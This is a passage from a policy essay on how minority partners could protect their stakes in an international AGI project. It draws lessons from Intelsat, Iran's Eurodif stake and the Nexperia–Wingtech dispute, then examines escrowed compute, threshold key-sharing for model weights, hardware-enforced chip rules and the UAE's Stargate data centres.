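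Intelsat's position weakened as its richer members found alternatives. Countries launched domestic satellites in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, President Reagan decided in 1984 to allow American companies to compete with Intelsat, and fibre-optic cables later took over most telephone traffic between major cities. Intelsat had to charge every user the same price for the same service, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, poorer countries paid less too. But rich countries had less and less reason to support this arrangement, especially after the Cold War ended, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Nobody seized the poorer members' shares, but those members lost an organisation that had given them cheap access and a vote.

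### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out MacAskill's plan and includes a draft treaty in plain English. A group of governments would own the project and hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. The governments would pay for training runs three to ten times larger than there would otherwise be. MacAskill hopes this would put the project far enough ahead of its competitors that it could slow down at dangerous moments.

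The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, could join later, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. He suggests that Taiwan could get cheaper shares in return for providing factories.

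| Holder | Share of the project | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders | 15% together | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% together | Not clear |
| Later members, including companies | Up to 23% | Countries only |

Founders would invest in proportion to their shares and receive a return. A training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, in which case the United States would have to provide at least $520 billion and the other eight founders at least $150 billion between them. If the project became worth $20 trillion, those eight founders' stakes would be worth an average of $375 billion each.

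Countries with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2% and would not get one.

In return, members would stop frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty is less strict, since it would let a member train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations (a hundred times the threshold in Sanders's bill) if the project approved. Inspectors would have to confirm that the model could not do much of the work of AI research by itself.

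Countries that didn't join but respected the training limit and didn't attack members, including by hacking, would be "in good standing". They would receive 10% of the shares for free, with half divided equally between countries and half by population. They could also buy access to the project's models and trade in AI products. The project would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty and to give them a fair share of newly valuable resources. Every other country would lose all AI-related trade.

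This would be much better for the low-income country that couldn't afford Anthropic's shares. If 190 countries were in good standing, the country's 20 million people would receive about 0.04% of the project without paying anything. If the project were worth $20 trillion, their stake would be worth nearly $8 billion, or about $390 a person. But the project would decide which countries were in good standing, so it could also take the shares away.

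### Counting the votes

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea of MacAskill's plan as giving other countries real influence over a few important decisions while the United States handles the rest. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Major decisions include releasing a model, choosing the company that builds it, changing the treaty and setting limits on the values the AI follows. MacAskill wants those limits to prevent an AI from being loyal to one country or person.

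The draft treaty leaves out the requirement for six founders. It also does not specify whether the two-thirds threshold applies to all shares or only to voting shares. If it applies to all shares, the United States would need nearly 15 more percentage points, and the other founders hold exactly 15 between them. If those founders had equal stakes and nobody else voted, all eight of them would have to agree with the United States. If only voting shares count, and only the founders have joined so far, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or about 78%, and could pass every major decision alone, including changes to the treaty.

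Intelsat's fourteen protected decisions included budgets and large contracts, whereas in MacAskill's plan the United States could decide most spending alone. The draft is also unclear about whether the United States could use a powerful model internally without a supermajority. This may just be an oversight in a rough draft, but a minority owner's control rights would depend on the answer. The members would have to agree on a safety policy by two-thirds, which might close the gap if they wrote it carefully.

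Enforcing the treaty is also a major decision. This is a more serious problem, because the other members have at most 48% of the votes and so could never punish the United States for breaking its promises. The draft doesn't provide for arbitration or set rules for leaving.

MacAskill has become more hesitant about the plan since first writing it, according to Forethought's notes to the version he posted on a public forum. He now thinks a rapid burst of AI progress through better software alone might be smaller than he expected, and that ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI do what people intend. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly. He also worries that a single project could be slow and bureaucratic, and that it could concentrate too much power compared with well-regulated private companies. He admits that the plan leaves most of humanity underrepresented, but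 thinks the United States wouldn't agree to have less influence. Forethought doesn't currently plan to develop the idea further.

Bostrom had objected that an Intelsat-style body would have no private owners to defend it. MacAskill's plan would partly address this by letting companies and individuals buy non-voting shares.

### Would an AGI project need its partners?

The United States continually needed its Intelsat partners because even the best satellites couldn't connect a call to Paris without a working ground station in France. The partners made the network more valuable, which gave them bargaining power until cables offered callers another route.

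The United States can run an AI model and serve domestic customers without a foreign partner, but it needs other countries' help to build the computers. Forethought considers the United States more dependent on allies for AGI than it was for satellites, because it relies on TSMC for chips and on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that make them. Forethought adds that this could change if the United States developed its own chip industry, or once it owned enough chips to build AGI.

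The second possibility matters more for a minority owner, because the partners would bring it about themselves. If AGI required 30 million advanced chips, and the United States had 10 million and received 5 million a year, a threat to stop deliveries would be very serious in the first year. After four years, the United States would have all the chips it needed, and the threat would no longer prevent it from building AGI. If better software halved the requirement to 15 million, the threat would stop working after one year. MacAskill describes a scenario in which software becomes 100,000 times more efficient within a year, which would probably end the dependence on deliveries at once.

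A country with AGI would still depend partly on its partners, because it would want many more chips to run more copies of the AGI, and a boycott could slow its growth. Building a complete chip industry takes years, even for a rich country, and nobody knows how much AI would speed this up. The partners' bargaining power would probably last for several years after the project started, then shrink quickly once AGI could design factories and machines. The partners could also close their markets to the project's products or stop their citizens from working on the project. But an American economy growing quickly with AI would need foreign customers less, and AI researchers could replace human ones.

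MacAskill thinks the other countries' threats might not need to be very believable, because the United States would give up so little by agreeing to the project. This is a reasonable argument for why the United States might join, but it doesn't solve the commitment problem once AGI exists.

The draft treaty is also temporary. Its members would have to replace it within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. Intelsat's European members could expect to be stronger when they renegotiated, but the AGI project's smaller owners would probably be weaker and might have nothing left that the United States needed. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is likely to grow. The partners would do better to settle the permanent terms before AGI arrives, while the United States still needs their chips and machines.

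### If the United States took over the project

Suppose the project builds AGI and a future president orders the American data centres and the company running them to work only for the US government. In this example, the Netherlands owns 2% of the project, a stake worth $400 billion if the project is worth $20 trillion.

The Dutch could call for a vote to enforce the treaty, but the United States would block it. They could sue in an American court, but Congress could pass a law authorising the takeover, just as it passed a law cutting Britain off from atomic technology. The International Court of Justice could hear the case only if the United States had agreed to let it, and the draft treaty doesn't include such an agreement. If the treaty had copied Intelsat's arbitration clause, the Dutch could at least get a binding ruling, though they would still need some way to make the United States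 obey it.

The founders would also have some physical control. Half of the project's computers would be in founding countries outside the United States, whose governments could seize them. MacAskill's proposal, but not the draft treaty, also gives leaders of every founding country a switch that could disable the project's data centres, and divides the model weights among the founders. He concedes that the United States might refuse the switches, in which case each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. A government that used this power would destroy part of its own investment, so the threat works best if the United States believes that the other founders would rather lose everything than be shut out.

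The Dutch government could stop ASML from selling or servicing its machines. If the other chipmaking countries joined in, this would be their most powerful response, but it would take time to hurt a project that already had most of its chips. They could promise to resume deliveries if the United States restored their rights, but that offer would matter less the longer the project had been running.

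They could also try to build their own AGI. MacAskill mentions Airbus, which European governments created partly to avoid an American monopoly in passenger jets and which now has most of the market. Serious breaches of a treaty can release the other parties from their promises, so the Dutch and their allies might be free to start training frontier models. But they would start years behind because they had agreed not to train them. Intelsat's members were in a better position because the 1973 agreement let them set up separate satellite systems after consulting the other members. By 1983 the Europeans had launched a satellite for their own regional network.

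## Eurodif and Nexperia: foreign owners whose rights were suspended

Although nobody has yet shut a partner out of a jointly owned AI project, foreign owners in other strategic industries have kept their shares but lost the rights that came with them. In the 1970s Iran bought into Eurodif, a company that enriched uranium in France, and never received any of the fuel. The Chinese company Wingtech still owns the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, but it has been unable to vote its shares since October 2025 and no longer controls the company.

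### The terms of Iran's stake

The technology that enriches uranium for nuclear power stations can also make material for bombs, so countries guard it closely. Eurodif's founders agreed in 1973 to build one enrichment plant in France and sell its output to the countries that funded it. Sweden soon withdrew, and Iran took over its 10% stake in 1975.

Iran held this stake indirectly, through a company called Sofidif. According to a 1977 American report that the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes, France owned 28% of Eurodif, Italy 25%, Belgium and Spain 11% each, and Sofidif, which was 60% French and 40% Iranian, the remaining 25%. Iran's economic interest in Eurodif was therefore 10%, but its voting power was probably much smaller. Unless Sofidif's rules gave Iran a veto, the French majority could decide how Sofidif voted, and France would have had 53% of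 the votes in Eurodif with an economic interest of 43%.

Iran also put in far more money than an ordinary shareholder would. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* recounts that in 1974 the Shah lent $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission to build the plant, in return for the right to buy 10% of the enriched uranium. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for enrichment in advance. Only French staff ran the plant, under French law alone, and the other partners had no access to the technology. They were deliberately kept out so that they could not copy the plant or divert its uranium. Urenco, a rival enrichment company, avoided this inequality by working under a treaty between its partners, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain.

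### Why no uranium arrived

Iran, not France, broke off the arrangement. The plant started up in 1979, the year of the Islamic Revolution. Ayatollah Khomeini had no interest in nuclear power at first, so the new government cancelled the agreement with Eurodif and stopped Iran's payments.

France then owed Iran a $1 billion loan plus interest, and French companies claimed that Iran owed them money for the cancelled orders. According to the summary of *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*, Eurodif and Sofidif persuaded a Paris commercial court to freeze nine billion francs of the French state's debt as security for their claims. Iran objected that the courts of one state can't seize another state's property. In 1984 France's highest civil court held that this immunity doesn't protect money that a state has committed to the commercial venture that gave rise to the claim against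 it.

Iran's first real progress came outside the courts. Late in 1986 France and Iran agreed to send the dispute over the loan to international arbitration, and France repaid $330 million, according to MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute* (1987). France was then trying to free French hostages held by pro-Iranian groups in Lebanon, which may explain the payment better than Iran's legal case does. By late 1989 officials were meeting every month, alternately in Paris and Tehran.

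In October 1991 an arbitration tribunal in Lausanne ordered Iran to pay three French companies 4.06 billion francs ($716 million) for cancelled nuclear reactors (MEES's *Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute* (1991)). This claim was separate from Eurodif's, but both arose from the same change of policy in 1979.

The governments settled the loan at the end of 1991. Iran received a total of $1.6 billion, including interest, and the French companies received compensation for their losses, partly from an export insurer. American prices had risen about 2.8-fold since the Shah made the loan in 1974, so $1.6 billion was worth about $580 million in 1974 dollars. Iran got back more dollars than it had lent, but they bought about two-fifths less than the original loan would have in 1974.

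By then Iran wanted the uranium again. The two foreign ministers were due to sign a settlement in July 1991, but a last-minute Iranian request for enriched uranium stopped them, according to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. Paris reportedly refused because Iran had no working nuclear power station and so no obvious civilian use for the fuel. France also maintained that the delivery contract had expired in 1990, while the two sides were arguing about money. Iran's shares did not help, because its right to buy uranium came from that contract.

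Iran remained a shareholder. The website Akhbarboom reproduces what appears to be a later French government reply to a journalist, confirming that Iran's atomic energy organisation still held 40% of Sofidif. The journalist had asked about dividends of €17 to €18 million in 2006. In December 2006 the United Nations ordered countries to freeze the Iranian organisation's assets, so later dividends presumably went into a blocked account.

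Iranian officials have since used Eurodif to argue that foreign fuel supplies are unreliable and that Iran must enrich its own uranium. They leave out Iran's cancellation in 1979, and they had a reason to tell the story this way because their government wanted its own enrichment programme. Still, France did refuse Iran enriched uranium from the plant at a time when Iran's shares were not in dispute.

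### The Dutch order and the court

Nexperia makes simple chips that car and electronics makers buy by the billion. Factories in Germany and Britain produce most of the silicon wafers, and plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut them into chips, package them and test them, according to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). Before the dispute, about 70% of shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Wingtech bought Nexperia in 2019, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became its chief executive.

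In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. On 29 September 2025 it extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, including Nexperia. The next day Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economy minister, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a law that no minister had used since 1952. He said Zhang was improperly moving production equipment, money and know-how to a foreign company that Zhang controlled outside the group, and that there were plans to close or shrink the European sites afterwards.

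For one year, Nexperia could not move parts of the business or dismiss executives without the government's permission (*Update on company developments*, 2025). The minister could block or reverse decisions, but he did not take the shares and denied that the state had taken control.

Wingtech lost its votes in a separate proceeding. On 1 October three senior executives asked the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, to investigate Nexperia. The court suspended Zhang and, after an emergency hearing, ruled on 7 October that he should stay suspended. It also appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote and placed all but one of the shares under an independent administrator. The court upheld these measures in February 2026, when it ordered a full investigation. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation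 at Nexperia* explains that the shares remain the property of Yuching Holding, Wingtech's subsidiary, and that Yuching keeps one so that it can attend shareholder meetings and receive information.

The main dispute is whether this protected Nexperia from a bad manager or in effect expropriated its owner. The court said that the minister's order played no part in its decision, and found signs that Zhang had handled a conflict of interest carelessly and changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues. The complaint came from Nexperia's own executives. But the American rule, the order and the petition came on three consecutive days. Van Gerven (2025), in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*, reads the October ruling as showing that Zhang had resisted changes that would have let Nexperia count as fully Dutch and escape the American rule. On that reading,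 one of the main problems with Wingtech's ownership was that it was Chinese, and better management alone might not have preserved it.

### The factories that stopped obeying

China retaliated on 4 October 2025 by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Carmakers ran short of chips, and some companies had to stop production.

The Chinese subsidiary also stopped taking orders from the Netherlands. In October its managers told employees to follow local instructions and said they could refuse outside ones. Head office then stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plants. The administrator's votes formally gave the court's appointees control of all of Nexperia's subsidiaries, including the one in Dongguan, but in practice the appointees controlled only the European and Southeast Asian sites. Wingtech had almost no votes, but the managers of the Chinese sites sided with it.

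Pressure from China worked on the minister but not on the court. After the United States and China announced a deal on 1 November to resume exports, and Chinese permits began to arrive, Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it. The company still had to tell him if it moved equipment or know-how between its sites. The court's measures remained in place, and he cited them as one reason he could suspend the order. The court's independence, which is supposed to protect foreign owners from politicians, also meant that a diplomatic deal couldn't restore the owner's votes.

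Over the following year, each half of the company learned to operate without the other. At a trade fair in Beijing in November 2026, the head of Nexperia China said that it now had a local supply chain from design to manufacturing, according to ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026). It was still transferring existing products to Chinese wafers, but he claimed that delivery times for some components had fallen from 12–16 weeks to 4–6. Outsiders can't easily check these claims, which he made while Nexperia was suing Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese subsidiaries in Amsterdam for $2 billion, partly for building that separate supply chain.

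### Two courts with opposite orders

By late 2026 a Chinese court had taken measures against Nexperia's Dutch companies similar to those the Dutch court had taken against Wingtech. Nexperia B.V., a Dutch company, owns the Chinese subsidiaries, so it is the foreign shareholder in China. A Dongguan court froze about 2.14 billion yuan ($300 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia B.V. and a sister company. Wingtech learned in late August that Nexperia B.V.'s stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries were also frozen, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026).

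In November the Dongguan court also barred six defendants from selling or diluting shares in Nexperia. The Amsterdam court effectively responded on 11 November, finding that Wingtech and Nexperia China had undermined its rulings and ordering them not to interfere in the business or with the court's appointees (Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026)). It also told Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech announced an appeal and said the order had no legal effect in China, according to the state-run newspaper's *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*.

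Each court can effectively enforce its orders only against people and property within its reach. The Amsterdam court can most easily collect a penalty from what Wingtech owns in the Netherlands, which is mainly Nexperia. The Dongguan court can create difficulties for the Dutch appointees if they travel to China or if Nexperia wants its Chinese assets back, but it can't stop an administrator in Amsterdam from signing a share transfer.

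The court's appointees are looking for investors who might buy a minority or a majority of Nexperia, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says it rejected their proposal that it keep the Chinese operations and only a minority stake in the rest. The appointees deny planning to divide the company. Stefan Tilger, the interim chief executive and one of the three executives who went to court, thinks the Chinese operations and the rest of the company could still reunite. He told Reuters that Wingtech holds the economic interest and would be owed fair compensation in a sale, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *安世半导体CEO：仍有可能与中国业务重新整合* (2026).

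That leaves open what a fair price would be. A buyer's offer would reflect that Nexperia has lost its largest packaging plant and that two courts are disputing its shares. If Nexperia was worth $6 billion before the split and sold for $3 billion afterwards, Wingtech could receive the full market price and still lose half the value of its stake. Investors in Shanghai seem to expect something like this. Wingtech's shares fell more than 70% between the start of 2026 and mid-November, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026), although they may have fallen for other reasons too.

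### What each owner lost, and when

| Owner | Right | Lost | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Repayment of its loan (economic) | Frozen after its default in 1979 | $330 million in late 1986, $1.6 billion in total by the end of 1991 |
| Iran | Shares in Sofidif (economic) | Never | Not applicable |
| Iran | Uranium from the plant (economic) | Iran cancelled in 1979; France refused in 1991 | Never |
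| Iran | Votes (control) | Never, but worth little | Not applicable |
| Iran | Running the plant (operational) | Never had it | Not applicable |
| Wingtech | Ownership of Nexperia (economic) | Never, but worth less | Not applicable |
| Wingtech | Votes and choice of chief executive (control) | October 2025 | Not by November 2026 |
| Wingtech | Plants outside China (operational) | October 2025 | Not by November 2026 |
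| Nexperia B.V. | Free use of its shares in Chinese subsidiaries (control) | August 2026 | Not by November 2026 |
| Nexperia B.V. | Chinese plants (operational) | October 2025 | Not by November 2026 |

Legal ownership was the most durable right in both countries. France let Iran keep its shares through a revolution, a hostage crisis and a twelve-year lawsuit, and the Dutch court deliberately left Wingtech's property in Wingtech's name. This only mildly supports Bostrom's view that property law protects foreigners better than political promises do, because an owner can keep every share and still lose most of what made the shares worth buying.

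Operational control depended on where the plants were. Iran had no control because the only plant was in France. Wingtech kept control of the Chinese factories even without votes, while Nexperia B.V. lost control of them despite owning 100% of the companies that ran them. A foreign owner who wants to keep using a technology after a dispute with the host country therefore needs some of that technology at home and staff who can run it.

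### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Wingtech owned all of Nexperia, and its founder ran the company, so he could have moved its technology abroad. A passive foreign state fund with 1% of an AI developer couldn't do that, so a court would probably have much less reason to suspend its votes. A 1% stake also wouldn't bring the company under an American rule that applies only when blacklisted owners hold half or more.

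The sums were also small for the countries involved. The $1.6 billion that Iran received in total was about an eighth of one percent of France's output in 1991, so France could settle for the sake of better relations at little cost. A tenth of a leading country's AI profits could be too large to give up so easily.

China could answer the Dutch order within days because European carmakers needed chips from Dongguan. Most foreign shareholders in AI companies can't make a comparable threat. Chipmaking countries can, for as long as the AI leader needs their supplies. That dependence can end quickly. Nexperia China found other wafer suppliers in about a year, while the lawsuits were still going on.

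Delay harmed Iran less than it would harm a shareholder in an AI project. Enriched uranium was much the same product in 1991 as in 1979, and other countries sold it. If a partner regained access to an AI project after twelve years, or perhaps after two, the models it had paid for would be obsolete. It would need access to the current models, which a court ruling on an old contract may not grant.

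Foreign owners could be in a stronger position with AI than with factories, because model weights can be copied and held in both countries at once. When Nexperia split, each side lost the other's factories. A partner that already had a copy of the weights, and enough computers of its own to run the model, could keep using it after the host cut it off, which Iran could never have done with a plant in France. The copy would stop improving unless the partner could also train new models. But a host may refuse to hand over a copy, just as France kept its enrichment technology from Eurodif's partners. The alternative is to place computing power abroad while the host keeps some control over the models that run on it.

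## Escrowed computing power and divided control of AI models

Iran's shares in Eurodif never gave it a way to enrich uranium. A follower in AI could instead ask for chips on its own territory, a claim on a reserve of computing power that a third party runs, or part of the key that unlocks a model's weights. These pay no dividends, but each gives the follower some operational control.

| Claim | What the holder could do | Status in late 2026 |
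|---|---|---|
| Chips on the follower's territory | Run or train models, if it has the weights and the staff | Exists, most prominently in the Gulf |
| Reserve run by a third party | Use the chips if the leader breaks its promise | Proposal only |
| Part of the key to a model's weights | Help to approve or block the model | The cryptography exists, but sharing control of a leading model this way is a proposal |
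| Chips that enforce agreed conditions | Rely on the hardware to refuse forbidden uses | Proposal, though some components exist |

### A reserve in neutral hands

In an escrow of computing power, chips would serve as the leader's deposit. The leader pays for, say, 50,000 chips, and a trustee installs them in a country that both sides trust. The contract lists what counts as a breach, such as a missed payment, and names arbitrators to decide whether one has happened. If they find a breach, the trustee lets the follower use the chips.

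No leader seems to have placed computing power in escrow as security for a promise to share AI benefits. The nearest existing institutions are public supercomputers, such as those of the European Union's EuroHPC programme, which share computing power but don't hold it as security. Dennis and colleagues fear that providers could use the power to withdraw access for coercion. An escrow would give that power to the trustee instead of the leader.

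The follower would also need a model to run. Unless the trustee held an encrypted copy of the leader's weights, the follower could run only its own models or those that developers give away, which are usually weaker. The leader would have to replace the copy whenever it built a better model. The escrowed chips would also lose value over time. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) notes that advanced AI chips have only a short period of peak performance before the next generation appears. Rather than leave the chips idle, the trustee could rent them to universities and spend the rent on newer chips.

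### Any three of five

A threshold scheme divides a secret among several people so that a large enough group can recover it and a smaller group learns nothing about it. For example, five governments could use one to let any three of them unlock a model. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979, and *Truth, Justice, and Secrecy* (2025), a paper on dividing goods fairly in private, gives a compact definition of such schemes.

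1. The developer encrypts the weights with a secret key. In this example the key is 42, though a real one could have 78 digits.
2. A computer picks two random numbers, say 7 and 3, and writes the formula 42 + 7*x* + 3*x*². Whenever a result exceeds 100, it divides by 101 and keeps the remainder.
3. It gives the first member the result for *x* = 1, the second the result for *x* = 2, and so on. The five members receive 52, 68, 90, 17 and 51. The computer then erases the key and the formula.
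4. To run the model, three members combine their numbers. The first three would calculate 3 × 52 − 3 × 68 + 90 = 42. Any other three would use different multipliers and get the same key.

Two members can't do this. If they have only 52 and 68, every key from 0 to 100 fits their numbers equally well, so they know no more about the key than an outsider does.

After the fourth step, however, somebody has the whole key and could keep it. Threshold decryption avoids this by having each member do part of the decryption with its own part of the key, so nobody ever assembles the whole key. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) applies the technique to factories that want to calculate a total without revealing their individual figures. With an AI model, the decrypted weights would still have to be in a computer's memory while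 the model ran, and the operator could copy them.

If all five members had to agree, any one of them could stop the model by refusing or by being offline. If each member were unreachable on 5% of days, independently of the others, a five-of-five lock could not be opened on about 23% of days, compared with about 0.1% for a three-of-five lock. A leader that wanted its own veto could have the developer encrypt the weights a second time, with a key that only the leader held.

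### Chips that check the rules

To stop the operator from copying the weights, or from running the model after the members withdraw their approval, the lock would have to be part of the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes a system that could do this. According to a companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), each AI chip would have a secure enclosure that checks the chip's operation against agreed rules. The parties could update the rules, and rivals could inspect the design because it would be open source. If someone tried to break into the enclosure, it could permanently disable the chip.

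For a shared model, the chip might unlock the weights inside the enclosure only after three of the five members approve, then erase them after 24 hours unless three members approve again. Whoever can update the rules could remove this requirement, so updates would also need approval from three members.

Some components already exist. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sells processors that can keep a customer's model encrypted from the cloud company and show which software they are running. But this feature mainly protects against remote attackers and the cloud company's staff, not against a government that can take a chip apart in a laboratory. The 2025 reports describe unsolved problems and possible designs, which range from software changes to custom chips. As of late 2026, no chipmaker seems to be selling the full system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*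 (2025) warns that protecting weights against the most capable governments could take many years. The hardware may therefore not be ready for a follower that needs protection before 2030.

### The data centres in the Gulf

Chips on a follower's territory are the only one of these claims available today, and the United Arab Emirates is the main example. During Donald Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments announced a five-gigawatt campus of AI data centres near Abu Dhabi. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in return for American chips, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

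American companies were to own most of the chips. Malay Mail (2025) reported a preliminary deal for 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the UAE's advanced chips (The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*, 2025). In November 2025 the United States approved far fewer, letting G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, buy up to 35,000 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). A gigawatt of computing takes about 500,000 chips, so each company could buy enough for up to roughly 70 megawatts.

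The campus's first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, separates ownership from operation. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* says that G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), on Mohamed bin Zayed's website, says that G42 builds the cluster, while OpenAI and Oracle, an American cloud company, operate it. G42 would therefore own chips in its own country but rely on two American companies to run them. The computing power is for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

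OpenAI and Oracle could stop the computers by shutting down the software, and the UAE could do so by cutting the electricity or sending in the police. No published document gives the US government a way to turn off chips already in the UAE, but the Middle East Institute complained in January 2026 that Washington had not published its security requirements.

The US government's published powers cover chip deliveries. Under a rule of July 2026, G42 and its cloud business, Core42, can receive advanced chips without a licence for 270 days. After that they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the approved list, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. The rule also covers transfers inside the UAE, so G42 can't simply pass its chips to an unapproved organisation there. UAE government agencies have approval without the 270-day limit, but state-owned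 companies don't count as agencies.

G42's approval runs out in April 2027. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reported that the condition baffled export-control lawyers. It might mean registering in an American state or selling a majority of the company to Americans. G42 had already held exploratory talks about such a sale. If the sale went ahead, the UAE would keep the chips on its territory but lose control of the company that owned them. G42 would also struggle to sell "sovereign" computing to other governments, because American police with a warrant can demand data that American companies hold anywhere in the world.

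The UAE has some leverage. It has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and already owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft, which has influence in Washington, owns shares in G42. This leverage will last only while American companies need foreign money, and a follower without a sovereign wealth fund has none.

Progress is hard to verify. The UAE's ambassador to the United States said in May 2026 that the first chips had arrived (Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026)). Epoch AI expected the first 200 megawatts to be running in December, but its latest satellite image was a year old.

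### A tenth that becomes 1.6%

A safe reserve of chips can still become useless if the leader's computing power grows much faster. Suppose the leader's main cluster has a performance of 100 units and becomes 2.5 times as powerful every year, while the follower receives a fixed reserve of 10 units. The reserve falls from 10% of the cluster's performance to 4% after one year and 1.6% after two. The table compares a fixed reserve with one that gains 15 units every year.

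| Year | Leader's cluster | Fixed reserve of 10, as a share of the leader's | Reserve that gains 15 a year, as a share of the leader's | Reserve needed to stay at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| 1 | 250 | 4% | 10% | 25 |
| 2 | 625 | 1.6% | 6.4% | 62.5 |
| 3 | 1,562.5 | 0.64% | 3.5% | 156.25 |

A fixed yearly delivery, like the 100,000 chips that G42 was reportedly going to get, also falls behind unless the chips improve very quickly. To stay at 10% of the leader's performance, the reserve has to receive a tenth of the performance that the leader adds each year. By the third year, the original deposit is only 6.4% of the reserve that the follower needs, and the other 93.6% has to come from deliveries that were only promised when the two sides signed.

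This would also be expensive. Epoch AI projects that the full gigawatt at Stargate UAE will cost $37.9 billion. If the leader's cluster cost that much at the start, a 10% reserve would cost about $3.8 billion. If each dollar bought 40% more performance every year, keeping the reserve at 10% would cost another $4.1 billion in the first year, $7.3 billion in the second and $13 billion in the third.

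The leader could deposit more at the beginning, but for the reserve to equal 10% of the leader's cluster after three years, it would have to start out 56% larger than the cluster. It might be better for the trustee to hold money or shares, along with a contract to buy chips directly from the manufacturer, so that the leader couldn't stop deliveries merely by doing nothing. The leader's government could still ban the exports, as the UAE's experience shows.

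A follower country that mainly wants AI for its hospitals can accept a shrinking share of computing power, because ten units can run as many medical consultations in the third year as in the first, and more if the software improves. It can't accept a shrinking share if it wants to train competitive models or deter the leader from breaking its promise.

### Seizure, shutdown and repairs

Chips in the follower's territory are hard for the leader to seize but easier for others to destroy. In March 2026 Iran, retaliating for American and Israeli air strikes, damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April its armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, which is near an air base that hosts American troops, as a possible target. According to The Straits Times, officials now expect to spread the later phases of the campus across the country, and are considering underground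 sites and air defences. This will cost more, and large training runs work best when the chips are close together (The National, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

A trustee's reserve has a different weakness, because the country that hosts it could seize it. A Dutch court suspended Wingtech's voting rights for its own reasons, and a neutral host under pressure from the leader might also find reasons to act. Dividing the reserve among several countries would limit the loss but would again reduce performance somewhat.

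Remote shutdown is harder to rule out. AI chips rely on software from their manufacturer, and the leader's government could order the company to stop providing updates. Hardware that enforces conditions increases the follower's risk if the leader controls the rules, since the leader could misuse a mechanism meant to disable chips for legitimate reasons. The open-source design would help only if the follower could check that the chips it received matched the published plans.

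The follower would also need spare parts, but obsolescence is the bigger problem. Even if a tenth of the chips failed every year and nobody replaced them, 73% would still work after three years. Over the same period, the fixed reserve in the table would fall from 10% of the leader's cluster to 0.64%. A broken cooling system or network could stop all the chips at once, though, so the follower would need engineers who could repair those systems without the leader's help.

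Control over the electricity supply gives the host country an advantage. Stargate's first gigawatt would use almost three times as much power as all the UAE's data centres do now, and state-backed companies are building the plants to supply it. A poorer country might have the chips but not enough power to run them.

### The leader's own copies

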